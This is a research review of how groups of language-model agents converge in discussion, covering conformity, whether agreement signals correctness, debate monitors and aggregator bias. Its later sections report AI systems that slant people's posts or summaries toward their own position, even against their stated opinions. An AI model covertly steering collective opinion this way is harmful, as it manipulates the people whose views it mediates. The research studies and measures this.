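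Under the formula, a group can move outside the range of its opening opinions. Suppose an agent and its peer both assign COVID a probability of 0.60, and the agent's anchor is 0.95 with a strength of 0.34. The peer has no effect because the two agree, and the agent moves to 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.35 ≈ 0.72. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's opening value.

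Pokharel and Dantu tested three models on ten sets of symptoms. In each run, three copies of a model were arranged in a ring, each copy read one other copy's answer, and all three revised their answers five times. The researchers ran every case three times, fitted each formula to two of the runs, and used it to predict the third. They scored the predicted changes in opinion rather than the opinions themselves, so predicting no change earns no credit. A perfect score is 1, and a negative score means the formula did worse than predicting the average change every time.

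| Model | Averaging | Anchored averaging | Hidden anchor | Cases in which the hidden anchor did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

The hidden anchor clearly improved the forecasts for Llama but made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b. Its estimated strength was similar for all three models (0.34 to 0.36), but its location differed. Llama's anchors typically lay 0.33 beyond the opening range for the correct diagnosis, compared with 0.10 for the other two. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss-20b is anchored to its own first answer, but the evidence is thin because anchored averaging predicted the model's behavior no better than plain averaging did.

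The result is tentative because it comes from only ten cases, with three agents and five revisions. The range of plausible values for an anchor's strength included zero for 46% of Llama agents and 87% of gpt-oss-20b agents. Copies of one model can also start with such similar opinions that a slight rise in confidence takes them outside their opening range. All three models left that range by more than 0.02 in about three quarters of runs. Only Llama often left it by more than 0.10, in 77% of runs compared with 23% and 27% for the others. Without solo controls, we can't tell whether discussion played any part, since an agent might also become more confident by rereading its own answer. The anchors didn't make groups more accurate either. Llama groups ended on the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, and each of the others did so in 57%.

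### What a group adds to the model's own drift

An agent working alone should also drift toward a favored opinion, so solo runs can show what the group adds. Fadel and colleagues compared 108 group discussions with solo runs of the same agents, using three small models, four contested topics and three kinds of network. In 98 of the 108 comparisons, opinions ended with less variance in the group than in the solo runs, although variance also fell by an average of 44% in the solo runs.

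The direction in which opinions moved is more informative than the loss of variance. Each group started with 12 agents for, 12 against and one neutral, so averaging should leave it near neutral unless one side has much more influence. But in 53 groups, every agent that took a side ended on the same one. In each of the 21 unanimous groups, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme, either "strongly for" or "strongly against".

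The model's own drift doesn't explain this either. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is either extreme, the average agent started at 0.70. Solo agents became more moderate, ending at 0.60, while agents in groups ended at 0.78. The same scorer rated both kinds of run, so its tendency to exaggerate is unlikely to have produced movement in opposite directions. A better explanation is that the agents reinforced one another, as in Okawa's model of conformity.

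Chance also affected how far groups converged. Fadel and colleagues sorted the endings into five classes, from full consensus to no loss beyond the solo run. They ran every combination of model, topic and network three times, each with new random draws, which also changed which agent held which opening opinion. All three runs ended in the same class in only 8 of 36 combinations. The classes measure how far a group converged, not which side won, so they can't show whether a model consistently favored one side.

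The type of network made some difference. Only one side survived in 21 of 36 groups where everyone read everyone, compared with 20 for networks of two loosely connected blocks and 12 for "small-world" networks. In a small-world network, agents sit on a ring and read about six others, mostly close neighbors. Agents in the blocks read only slightly more peers than those on the ring, so the number of peers alone can't explain the pattern. But each random draw had only one block network and one small-world network, so the particular graphs may have been responsible.

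### Three remedies that buy a round

Fadel and colleagues also tried three changes to the procedure. In Private Anchor, each agent writes a private answer that no peer sees and is instructed to rely mostly on its own view in its public reply. In Role-Grounding Reasoning, each agent starts with an observation from its assigned job, such as nurse or accountant, and reasons from it.

The most elaborate remedy is Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate. It removes names, merges nearly identical arguments and brings back recent arguments from a side that has almost vanished. Each agent then answers twice, with the two sides listed in opposite orders. The agent changes its opinion only if both answers move in the same direction, and then by the smaller of the two shifts. An agent that hasn't moved for two rounds also has to answer a devil's advocate.

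| Remedy | Variance after ten rounds | Round in which variance had halved | Groups classed as unanimous or one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 2.8 | 53 of 108 |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 3.9 | 46 of 108 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 3.6 | 47 of 108 |
| Order-Balanced Debate | 0.226 | 4.0 | 5 of 108 |

(The halving round is an average over the groups whose variance did halve.)

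Each remedy delayed the loss by about one round, but the variance still halved by the end in 84 to 91 of the 108 groups. The best result was still below the solo average of 0.324. In groups without a remedy, about two thirds of the total loss occurred by the second round, so a one-round delay helps only if the discussion stops very early.

Order-Balanced Debate prevented most one-sided endings. Some of that success comes from its design, because an agent that must be persuaded twice changes its mind less often, whether or not the arguments are good. The model that scored the opinions also helped decide whether an agent could change its opinion, so its scores aren't an independent measure of the gain. Private Anchor made the agents slower to agree in public, but the variance of their private answers still halved in round 2.9 on average, about as early as with no remedy.

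### When the network changes the outcome

In Dhayalkar's groups, the network mattered far less than the model, but none of those networks sorted agents by opinion. People often mix with those who agree with them, and this tendency, called homophily, determines which arguments they hear.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied this sorting directly. In their simulations, 100 agents argued in pairs about whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. The agents began in two camps, one strongly agreeing and one strongly disagreeing. One network had links only between the camps, one had links only within them, and three had both kinds. Agents moved one step toward their partner on a seven-point scale when they accepted the partner's argument and one step away when they rejected it.

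With Llama 3.2 3B, ten agents that agreed could win over much of a camp of 90 that disagreed, but only when all links ran between the camps. Opinions stayed mostly on the disagreeing side when links were mixed, and "strongly disagree" remained the most common opinion when the camps were separate. The model and the opening opinions were the same in all these runs, so the differences in outcome came from the network.

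Averaging can explain part of this. If every link connects a member of one camp to a member of the other, the camp of ten has as many links in total as the camp of 90, so its members have nine times as many each on average. When agents average with randomly chosen neighbors, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of links. Each camp then has half the influence, and averaging should leave the group neutral, however small the minority. The Llama groups went past neutral, and "agree" became the most common opinion. Cau and colleagues had given the positive opinion to the minority because earlier work found that models accept positive statements more readily. That tendency would account for the extra movement.

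Gemma 3 4B barely changed its opinions in any of the networks until the researchers added a list of the neighbors' opinions to the prompt. A group with 30 agreeing and 70 disagreeing agents then moved toward agreement when most links ran between camps, but stayed mostly opposed when at least half of the linking preference was for an agent's own side. The same list helped Llama's camp of ten prevail in every network except the fully separated one. Simple conformity wouldn't predict this result, since most agents in some of these networks would have seen that their neighbors disagreed.

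The study covers one philosophical puzzle and two small models. It tested only one network at each level of sorting, with ten runs on each, so another network built the same way might behave differently. The researchers fixed the size of each step and made rejection move an agent away, but agents that write freely may not follow either rule.

### An experiment to separate the causes

In long discussions on contested topics, the network and the weight agents give one another largely determine how fast they agree, while the model and the topic usually have more influence over what they agree on. This does not hold when the network groups agents by opinion, when a discussion is short, or when agents reinforce one another so strongly that chance events early on affect the outcome.

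None of these experiments varies the model, network, wording and openings independently with real agents. One that did could use groups of 12 agents for 30 rounds, with these conditions:

- **Model:** two unmodified models, and two copies of a third trained toward opposite opinions. Brockers and colleagues used 725 messages per stance to train theirs. The copies differ in what they favor but have the same underlying design.
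- **Openings:** group means of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with the same spread. All models would start from identical texts, and the researchers would measure the opinions in those texts instead of trusting the assigned labels.
- **Network:** a sparse random network, one with equally many links that is sorted by opinion, and a dense random one. This separates sorting from the number of peers.
- **Wording:** a claim and its negation, each with and without a list of the neighbors' opinions.

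These conditions give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations. With ten repeats of each, the groups need about 518,000 replies per topic. Solo controls don't need networks or lists of neighbors, so they add only about 86,000 more. Yazici and colleagues' published collection contains more than 1.2 million replies, so the experiment is feasible.

If agents average opinions on a given network, raising every opening opinion by 0.2 would raise the final opinion by 0.2, whichever model is used. If each model instead pulls opinions steadily toward its own resting point, the effect of that increase would shrink toward zero over the rounds. With lock-in, repeated runs from identical openings would reach different outcomes. A model with a habit of agreeing would endorse both a claim and its negation. The two trained copies test the model's role most directly, because if they start from the same texts on the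 same network and end on opposite sides, their training decided the outcome.

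## Does agreement after discussion show that an answer is right?

Many systems treat agreement among agents as a sign that an answer is safe to use. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time. They all agree on 37% of questions, and when they do, they are right 93% of the time. On the rest they split two to one, and the majority is right 70% of the time.

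Now suppose the agents discuss every question until they agree. If the odd one out always gives in, the group is right 78% of the time, the same as a vote on the first answers. If the agents always recognize a right answer when they see one, the group is right 97% of the time, because it fails only when all three start out wrong. Both groups always end up agreeing, so how strongly their agreement supports an answer depends on why agents changed their answers.

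### What each view expects of a changed answer

On the drift view, agents move toward what the model favors, so they would make most of the same changes alone. Averaging and lock-in both imply that agents imitate their peers, and that the number of peers who hold an answer influences them more than whether it is right. If discussion leaves expected accuracy unchanged, helpful and harmful changes cancel out on average. Only the correction view implies that agents adopt right answers more readily than equally popular wrong ones.

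Hao and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these cases. The GPT-4o agents reconsidered each disputed question in three runs, one alone, one after seeing only their peers' answers, and one after reading their peers' reasoning. An agent that changed its answer when reconsidering alone counts as unstable, whatever it did in the other runs. An agent that kept its answer alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the answers counts as conforming. If it switched to a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning, they count the change separately.

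On MMLU-Pro, the study's main set of exam questions, agents changed their answers when working alone in 37% of 5,200 cases, conformed in 18%, and followed only the reasoning in 9%. They never changed their answers in 32%, and the remaining cases fit no category. In more than half of the cases where agents changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers, they had also changed them when working alone.

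| Benchmark and kind of change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, changed alone | 1,923 | 38% | 24% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, conformed | 960 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| MMLU-Pro, followed only the reasoning | 487 | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science), changed alone | 206 | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| GPQA-Diamond, conformed | 93 | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| BBEH (reasoning puzzles), conformed | 188 | 28% | 22% | 49% |
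| AGIEval (entrance and licensing exams), conformed | 165 | 28% | 27% | 44% |

Conforming agents made more corrections than new errors on all four benchmarks, but only the MMLU-Pro result clearly differs from an even split. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because Hao and colleagues checked each agent's stability with just one solo run. When they asked the GPQA-Diamond questions three times in identical, separate calls, 22% of the pairs of answers differed.

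The raw counts understate the agents' judgment, since an agent can't adopt a right answer that no peer gave. Among the stable agents that started out wrong, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% faced a correct majority. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents whose own answers had equal support. After seeing only their peers' answers, agents adopted an available right answer 33% of the time and a wrong one 24% of the time. When they also saw the reasoning, the rates were 40% and 32%, so reading the arguments did not increase their preference for right answers.

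Reading a peer's reasoning did the most harm to agents who were right but had no support. They adopted a peer's wrong answer 68% of the time after seeing the answers and 96% of the time after reading the reasoning, but there were only 98 such cases. Another test used cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. In those cases, a plausible but wrong explanation raised GPT-4o's adoption of a wrong answer from 64% to 87%, and it also raised adoption for two other models. Generic text that did nothing to solve the problem raised adoption for GPT-4o but lowered it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

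Discouraging imitation doesn't solve the problem. Hao and colleagues identified the 20% of agents most likely to switch answers and told them to judge independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

### Agreement as a warning signal

If agents mostly follow the majority, their final agreement should be a poor guide to which answers are right. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical exam questions in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*. Three agents with specialist roles answered alone, read a short report on all three analyses, and answered again. A further call to the model then chose the final answer.

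The researchers measured how well agreement separated right final answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50 and perfect separation 100. Agreement among the first answers scored between 62 and 69, depending on the model and the question set. Agreement after the consultation scored between 54 and 57.

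On the US exam questions, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time when the agents had started out unanimous, but only 58% to 63% of the time when they had started with a two-to-one split. When only the dissenting agent was right, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. A simulation on the recorded votes showed that agents switching regardless of which answer was right was enough to explain why agreement became a weaker sign of a right answer. Agreement also became a weaker sign when the agents were three different models, and when they read one another's full analyses instead of a report.

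The difference matters if a doctor reviews the doubtful cases. Suppose the system sends a doctor the 20% of answers with the least agreement. For Qwen3-32B on the US questions, Nguyen and colleagues found that 10.2% of the remaining answers were wrong when agreement was measured by the first votes, and 15.5% when measured by the final votes.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* tested seven models from different providers on judging whether pieces of code were correct. Unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96% moved toward the majority the judge had seen. Having the models judge again without seeing their peers' verdicts produced 80% of the rise in unanimity, and showing them those verdicts without reasons produced 91%. Showing them random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69%. These figures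 cover only code on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and the judges disagreed more on the excluded code.

A system therefore loses some of the warning signal even if its agents reconsider alone, though the amount seems to vary with the task. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94% to 99% of groups that began with a disagreement were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds of solo reflection. When a two-to-one split ended in unanimity, the initial majority won 73% to 83% of the time. The majority would win two thirds of the time if agents kept copying a randomly chosen member, so the lean toward the majority was moderate.

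A model's high confidence after discussion doesn't show that its answer is right either. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that models switching from a right answer to a wrong one gave the new answer an average probability of 0.92. A single wrong answer inserted into the prompt without a speaker swayed a model 92% of the time, compared with 51% when the same answer came from a named speaker. Some of what looks like deference to peers may therefore be a reaction to text in the prompt.

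### Early agreement in failed debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance and coding to find where discussions go wrong. A language model then labeled the errors in the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. One label, premature consensus, means that agents agreed before properly checking the answer.

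To see whether one error tends to follow another, they calculate the lift:

lift = (rate of the later error after the earlier one) / (rate of the later error after the same round in debates without the earlier one)

A lift of 1 means the later error is no more common than usual. After premature consensus, agents ignored a correction in 16.5% of debates, compared with a usual rate of about 10% (a lift of 1.62). They ignored the result of a tool, such as a calculator, in 11.6% of debates, compared with a usual rate of about 4% (a lift of 2.79).

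Premature consensus followed in 70.7% of debates with an ignored tool result, but the lift was only 1.37 because about half of comparable debates reached premature consensus anyway. Even a high lift would not show that one error caused the other, since a confusing question could lead to both.

The evidence is less clear on whether early agreement is a sign of a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues report premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. But the instructions for labeling failed debates were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the labeler of successful debates was not told the outcome. In another set of 304 debates, half right and half wrong, a labeler that was never told the outcome found premature consensus about equally often in both halves.

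The researchers used this set to test automatic monitors, which had to give a warning before the round in which an error began. Their best monitor tracked changes in answers and stated confidence but didn't use the messages. It caught 69% of cases of premature consensus in time, but 40% of its warnings were false. Overall, it classified 66% of debates correctly, compared with 56% for a monitor that never gave a warning. For disagreements that agents never settled on their merits, the figures were 58% and 55%. A monitor that used GPT-4.1 mini to read the messages caught only 46% of cases of premature consensus. If premature consensus is as common in debates that reach the right answer as in those that don't, even a correct warning would reveal little about whether the answer is right.

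The transcripts contain real corrections. Across six sets of questions, the initial majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and a third of those debates ended with the right answer. When the initial majority was right, groups abandoned it only 9% of the time. Much of the improvement came from medical questions, where agents could look things up in textbooks. On ethical judgments, groups lost a correct majority in 12% of debates and gained one in 3%.

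New evidence seems to matter more than additional agents. On two sets of questions that require linking several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three to seven agents made no significant difference.

### When models debate as judges

Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and these judges have known biases. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate reduces them. A judge scored two answers, a critic challenged the verdict, and the judge could then revise it, for three rounds. The researchers repeated each debate after swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them, claiming that most people preferred one, or asking the judge to reason first, none of which should affect the verdict. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that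 stayed the same.

Consistency fell in the first round for all nine pairs of judge and critic, on all four tests and both sets of questions. When DeepSeek-V3 played both roles, swapping the order left 82% of verdicts unchanged before debate, and 72% after one round and after three. Most other pairs didn't recover either, although a few returned to their starting level on individual tests.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying bias. But consistency would also fall if the judge's verdicts became more random, without order or length having any more influence than before. Repeating each debate with nothing changed would show how much of the drop is noise. The critic's instructions encouraged disagreement, which could easily cause a sound verdict to change. When the critic was instead built to ignore the order of the answers, consistency under swapping rose from 79% without debate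 to 83% after three rounds, with GPT-4o mini as judge.

### Overruling the majority

If discussion doesn't reliably persuade the majority to adopt a correct minority's answer, the system could still choose that answer afterward. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The agents still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 25.5% of them. That rate ranged from 14% on a test of pronoun reference to 47% on commonsense questions. Always picking the right side of these splits would have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

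When all three agents ended in agreement, their answer was about as reliable as the majority's answer when they split. By the paper's count, the majority was right on 74.5% of the split questions, which implies that the unanimous answer was right on about 74% of the rest. The comparison is rough because the count seems to treat the majority as right whenever the minority is wrong.

To decide when to overrule the majority, He and colleagues trained a small classifier on 22 features of each debate. Most describe the agents' behavior, such as whether the minority kept its position or how many agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Eight come from GPT-4o, which separately rates both sides' reasoning and looks for logical gaps without being given the right answer.

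The classifier overruled 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. Without the reasoning check the gain was 1.43 points, and with the check alone it was 0.57. When GPT-4o read the whole debate and picked the winner, it overruled 70 majorities correctly and 94 wrongly, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points. The classifier's gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same questions they scored it on. With the best single threshold for all the sets, the gain was 1.08 points.

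Checking only the steps where agents differ may work better. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merge the agents' solutions into a tree that branches wherever they take different steps. A model trained for the purpose then compares the branches at each split. In the gem puzzle, this model would only need to check whether there are 245 or 280 emeralds.

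This raised accuracy over a majority vote by an average of about 3.2 points across four ways of organizing the agents and four benchmarks. When only a minority of agents had the right answer, it recovered that answer 65% of the time on grade-school word problems and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems. An ordinary model judge did about as well as the vote overall. The agents were small models of three to eight billion parameters, so we don't know whether such a check would find as many errors with stronger agents.

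### Does the gain come from discussion or computation?

A group usually does more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should then do at least as well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a group write from C. The argument uses a result from information theory, the data processing inequality:

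I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Messages written from C can't contain more information about Y than C does. The consequence for accuracy follows in two steps:

1. Take any rule for predicting Y from M. An agent that sees C can generate the same messages itself and apply the same rule, so it makes errors equally often.
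2. The best rule for using C is therefore at least as accurate as the best rule for using M.

This argument compares ideal predictors, and real models are far from ideal. A math problem already determines its answer, so writing out the steps adds no information about the answer, yet models do better when they do it. Messages between agents might help in the same way. Tran and Kiela also point out that the inequality no longer favors the single agent if that agent uses its context poorly.

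They tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens (the text a model writes while reasoning), and groups divided that limit among their members. In the debate version, two agents answered the question and criticized each other, and an aggregator gave the final answer. In the sequential version, a planner split the question into steps for successive agents. In the ensemble, agents answered independently and a judge chose one of their answers.

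| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Sequential | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

On average, groups had a clear lead only at 100 tokens, where neither kind of system had room to reason usefully. The single agent led from 500 tokens up, but by less than one point over debate at the highest limits. Some models differed from the average. On the harder set at 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate, 41.9% alone, and 45.5% alone with a prompt that encouraged longer thinking. The token limit is only a maximum, and Tran and Kiela report that single agents used far fewer thinking tokens than groups did.

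The researchers also compared the single agent with the sequential group after damaging the input to Qwen3-30B in four ways. The group did better when 70% of the tokens were masked or replaced with random ones, but it had no clear advantage when tokens were deleted or irrelevant sentences were added. The agents in this group divided up the work instead of debating, so the result is weak evidence on whether discussion can repair a damaged context.

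Other comparisons also found that discussion took more computation without improving accuracy. In Hao and colleagues' study, discussion with full reasoning used 57% more tokens than solo reconsideration, and accuracy by vote was the same. On the US medical questions, Nguyen and colleagues' consultation took nine calls per question and scored 83.3% with Qwen3-32B, while a vote of five independent answers scored 86.3%. Consulting only when the first votes were split was nearly as accurate as always consulting and took 4.5 to 7 calls on average.

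Extra computation doesn't explain every gain, though. In the recursive self-aggregation experiments, having the model merge solutions worked better on most tasks than taking a vote over an equal number of independent solutions. The tasks were mainly math, programming and puzzles, where a model can check the steps it reads.

### How to tell correction from imitation

If all the agents independently give the same first answer, that is evidence that the answer is right, though weaker evidence than the number of agents suggests, because copies of a model share mistakes. These first answers are a better guide than the agreement reached after discussion. That agreement adds little if the first answers were unanimous, and if they were split, the final answer is still doubtful unless the agents gained new evidence or someone has checked the disputed step.

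To measure correction on hard tasks, an experimenter could use problems with checkable answers that an agent gets wrong in several solo attempts. The agent would then read one of two solutions from a peer: a sound one, or a copy of equal length and tone with one planted error and a different final answer. Let a be the share of agents that adopt the sound solution's answer and e the share that adopt the flawed one's. Let a₀ and e₀ be the same shares when agents see only the final answers. The benefit of reading the reasoning is then

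(a − e) − (a₀ − e₀)

If agents only imitate, the result is zero because they follow both solutions equally often. Subtracting the second difference accounts for the possibility that a right answer may look more plausible even without an explanation. Hao and colleagues did not use paired solutions, but their matched rates give a rough estimate of (40.4 − 32.1) − (33.1 − 24.4) = −0.4 percentage points, or practically no benefit from reading the reasoning.

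The experimenter should also vary how many peers support the flawed answer, because if discussion corrects errors only when most peers are already right, it adds little to a vote. Collecting private answers would also help. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compares private and public answers to estimate how often agents withhold disagreement, which a count of public votes would record as agreement.

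## What a summary does to a group in theory

In the shared-summary design, agents learn about one another only from the aggregator's summary. The aggregator is usually a language model too, so it may favor an answer of its own, give some agents more space than others, or make mistakes. The agents' revised answers then go into the next summary, so a distortion too small to notice in one round can build up over many.

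### A small leaning over many rounds

A minimal model illustrates this, with numbers chosen for convenience rather than taken from an experiment. Let m be the group's mean opinion and b the opinion that the aggregator favors. The summary reports the position

s = (1 − c)·m + c·b

where c is the aggregator's share, the part of the summary that comes from its own leaning. Each agent then moves a fraction w of the way toward the summary:

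x_i(t+1) = (1 − w)·x_i(t) + w·s(t)

Two results follow:

1. Every agent adds the same amount, w·s, so this term cancels when we subtract one agent's opinion from another's. Each round therefore multiplies the disagreement between any two agents by 1 − w.
2. Averaging the rule over all agents gives m(t+1) = m(t) + wc·(b − m(t)). Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the group's mean to b by 1 − wc.

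Since c is less than 1, the disagreement shrinks faster than the distance to b. With w = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the factors are 0.5 for the disagreement and 0.95 for the distance.

| Rounds | Disagreement remaining | How far the mean has moved toward b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 13% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 20 | less than 0.001% | 64% |

The agents agree first and then drift together toward the position the aggregator favors. Suppose the group's mean starts at 0.3 and the aggregator favors 0.9. After five rounds the agents nearly agree on 0.44, slightly against the claim. The mean passes 0.5 in the eighth round and reaches 0.68 by the twentieth. Stopping the loop once the agents agreed would therefore give a result against the claim, while always running 20 rounds would give one in favor.

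The group ends at b whenever the leaning c is above zero, but a smaller c makes it take longer. Getting halfway takes about 14 rounds when c is 0.1 and about 138 when c is 0.01. Few loops run that long, so in practice only the early part of the drift matters.

Running the same agents with a different aggregator can show whether the drift comes from the aggregator or from an opinion the agents themselves favor, which you can't tell just by watching the group.

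### When agents keep part of their opening opinions

Agents often still have their first answers in the prompt. To represent this, let each agent keep a weight a on its opening opinion and give the rest to the summary, as in anchored averaging:

x_i(t+1) = a·x_i(0) + (1 − a)·s(t)

Once the group settles, its mean no longer changes, so m = a·m(0) + (1 − a)·[(1 − c)·m + c·b]. Solving for m gives

final mean = [a·m(0) + (1 − a)·c·b] / [a + (1 − a)·c]

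With a = 0.2 and c = 0.1, this is (0.2·m(0) + 0.08·b) / 0.28. The aggregator's leaning has a weight of 29% in the result, although its weight in each summary is only 10%. The group no longer ends at b, and agents stay 20% as far apart as they started. The group also completes a given fraction of its total shift sooner than it would without anchors, reaching about four fifths after five rounds.

The result depends heavily on a. With c still at 0.1, the aggregator's leaning would account for 83% of the result at the lowest average stubbornness that He and colleagues estimated (0.02) and 31% at the highest (0.18). The agents in that study read one another directly, without an aggregator, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

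### Small edits to every message

A language model can have the same influence without writing a summary. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a social network in which an AI system edits people's posts before others read them. People otherwise update their opinions by anchored averaging. In the simplest version, a post that expresses opinion x reaches readers as (1 − c)·x + c·b, so the AI moves it a fraction c of the way toward its own position b. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes position.

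Opinions in this model provably always settle. If everyone is equally stubborn and receives as much influence as they give, the average opinion settles at the value given by the formula above. The average therefore ends up the same whether the AI slants one shared summary or slants every message by the same proportion.

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the final shift with the one-off bias, which is how much the AI would change the average opinion by editing everyone's opening post once. The final shift is larger by a factor of

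(1 − a) / [a + (1 − a)·c]

The factor is about 2.9 when a = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The slant accumulates because people adopt part of it, write new posts from their changed opinions, and have those posts edited in turn. The weight people keep on their opening opinions, a, limits this accumulation. The factor can never exceed (1 − a)/a, which is 4 when a = 0.2, and with c = 0.1 it falls below 1 once a exceeds about 0.47.

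To find realistic values for the slant, the researchers had nine language models draft or polish social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's meaning. Gemma 3 12B's polishing shifted posts in favor of five of six topics and against the sixth, atheism. The researchers then simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the shifts measured for Gemma instead of a straight-line formula. When 60% of users had their posts edited, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large shift, since the ratio is also high when the one-off bias is tiny. The users were simulated too, so the experiment tests what the opinion model implies, not whether real people would respond this way.

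An aggregator's stated opinion is a poor guide to b. Across models and topics, stated opinions correlated only moderately with the slant of the models' edits (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favorable, but their edits tended to push posts in the opposite direction. Instructions can also affect the slant. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the prompt behind a feature on X that explains posts, Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. Without a guideline that encouraged Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

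### Errors that always point the same way

A leaning toward b weakens as the group approaches b. An aggregator might instead make the same error every time, such as overstating support for a claim by 0.02. Banerjee and Compte (2023), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, study such errors in groups of people who misread one another.

Under plain averaging, a constant error in how agents read each other's opinions provably almost always pushes those opinions in one direction without limit. An error by one agent is enough. If that agent reads everyone as slightly more favorable than they are, it moves above the others, they catch up, and it moves above them again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group would end up at one end.

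Anchoring stops this. If all agents keep a weight a on their opening opinions and all misread the group by the same error ξ, their mean settles at a distance of

(1 − a)·ξ / a

from where it would otherwise have been. With ξ = 0.02, the final shift is 0.08 if a is 0.2, and 0.38 if a is 0.05.

A single anchored agent is enough to keep the group's opinions from drifting without limit, but the unanchored agents' opening opinions then have no effect on the final result, which depends only on the anchored agent's opening opinion and the accumulated errors. Keeping the first answer in just one agent's prompt would therefore be a poor safeguard.

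More anchoring limits errors but makes agents learn less from one another. Banerjee and Compte calculate the best compromise for two agents whose opening opinions are equally accurate. Even when the typical reading error is a hundredth of the typical error in an opening opinion, the pair does best if each agent keeps 13% of the weight on its opening opinion. If each agent chose the weight that made its own final opinion most accurate, it would keep only about 6%, because it would not take into account the errors it passes on to the other.

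At the same level of anchoring, errors accumulate more in a star network than in a ring or a group where every agent reads every other. The central agent's error reaches all the others at once, as an aggregator's would.

### Unequal weight without a leaning

An aggregator with no opinion of its own can still change the outcome by giving some agents more weight than others. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyze this case for AI systems that learn from what people write and then influence what they believe. People average one another's opinions without anchors and give some weight to the AI's output, which changes as

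output(t+1) = ρ·output(t) + (1 − ρ)·(α_1·x_1(t) + … + α_n·x_n(t))

The weights α sum to 1, and ρ is how much of its previous output the AI keeps. An aggregator that writes each summary only from the latest answers has a ρ near zero.

Everyone still ends at a weighted mean of the opening opinions, so the aggregator can only change the weights. Whether this helps depends on how fairly the network would weight those opinions without the aggregator.

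Suppose one camp is twice as large as the other, and two people are five times as likely to be linked if they are in the same camp. If everyone's opening opinion is equally reliable, the larger camp should have 67% of the influence. Without an aggregator it gets 76%, because its members have more links. An aggregator could correct this by giving the smaller camp extra weight, but the right weight depends on how segregated the network is and how much each camp relies on the summary.

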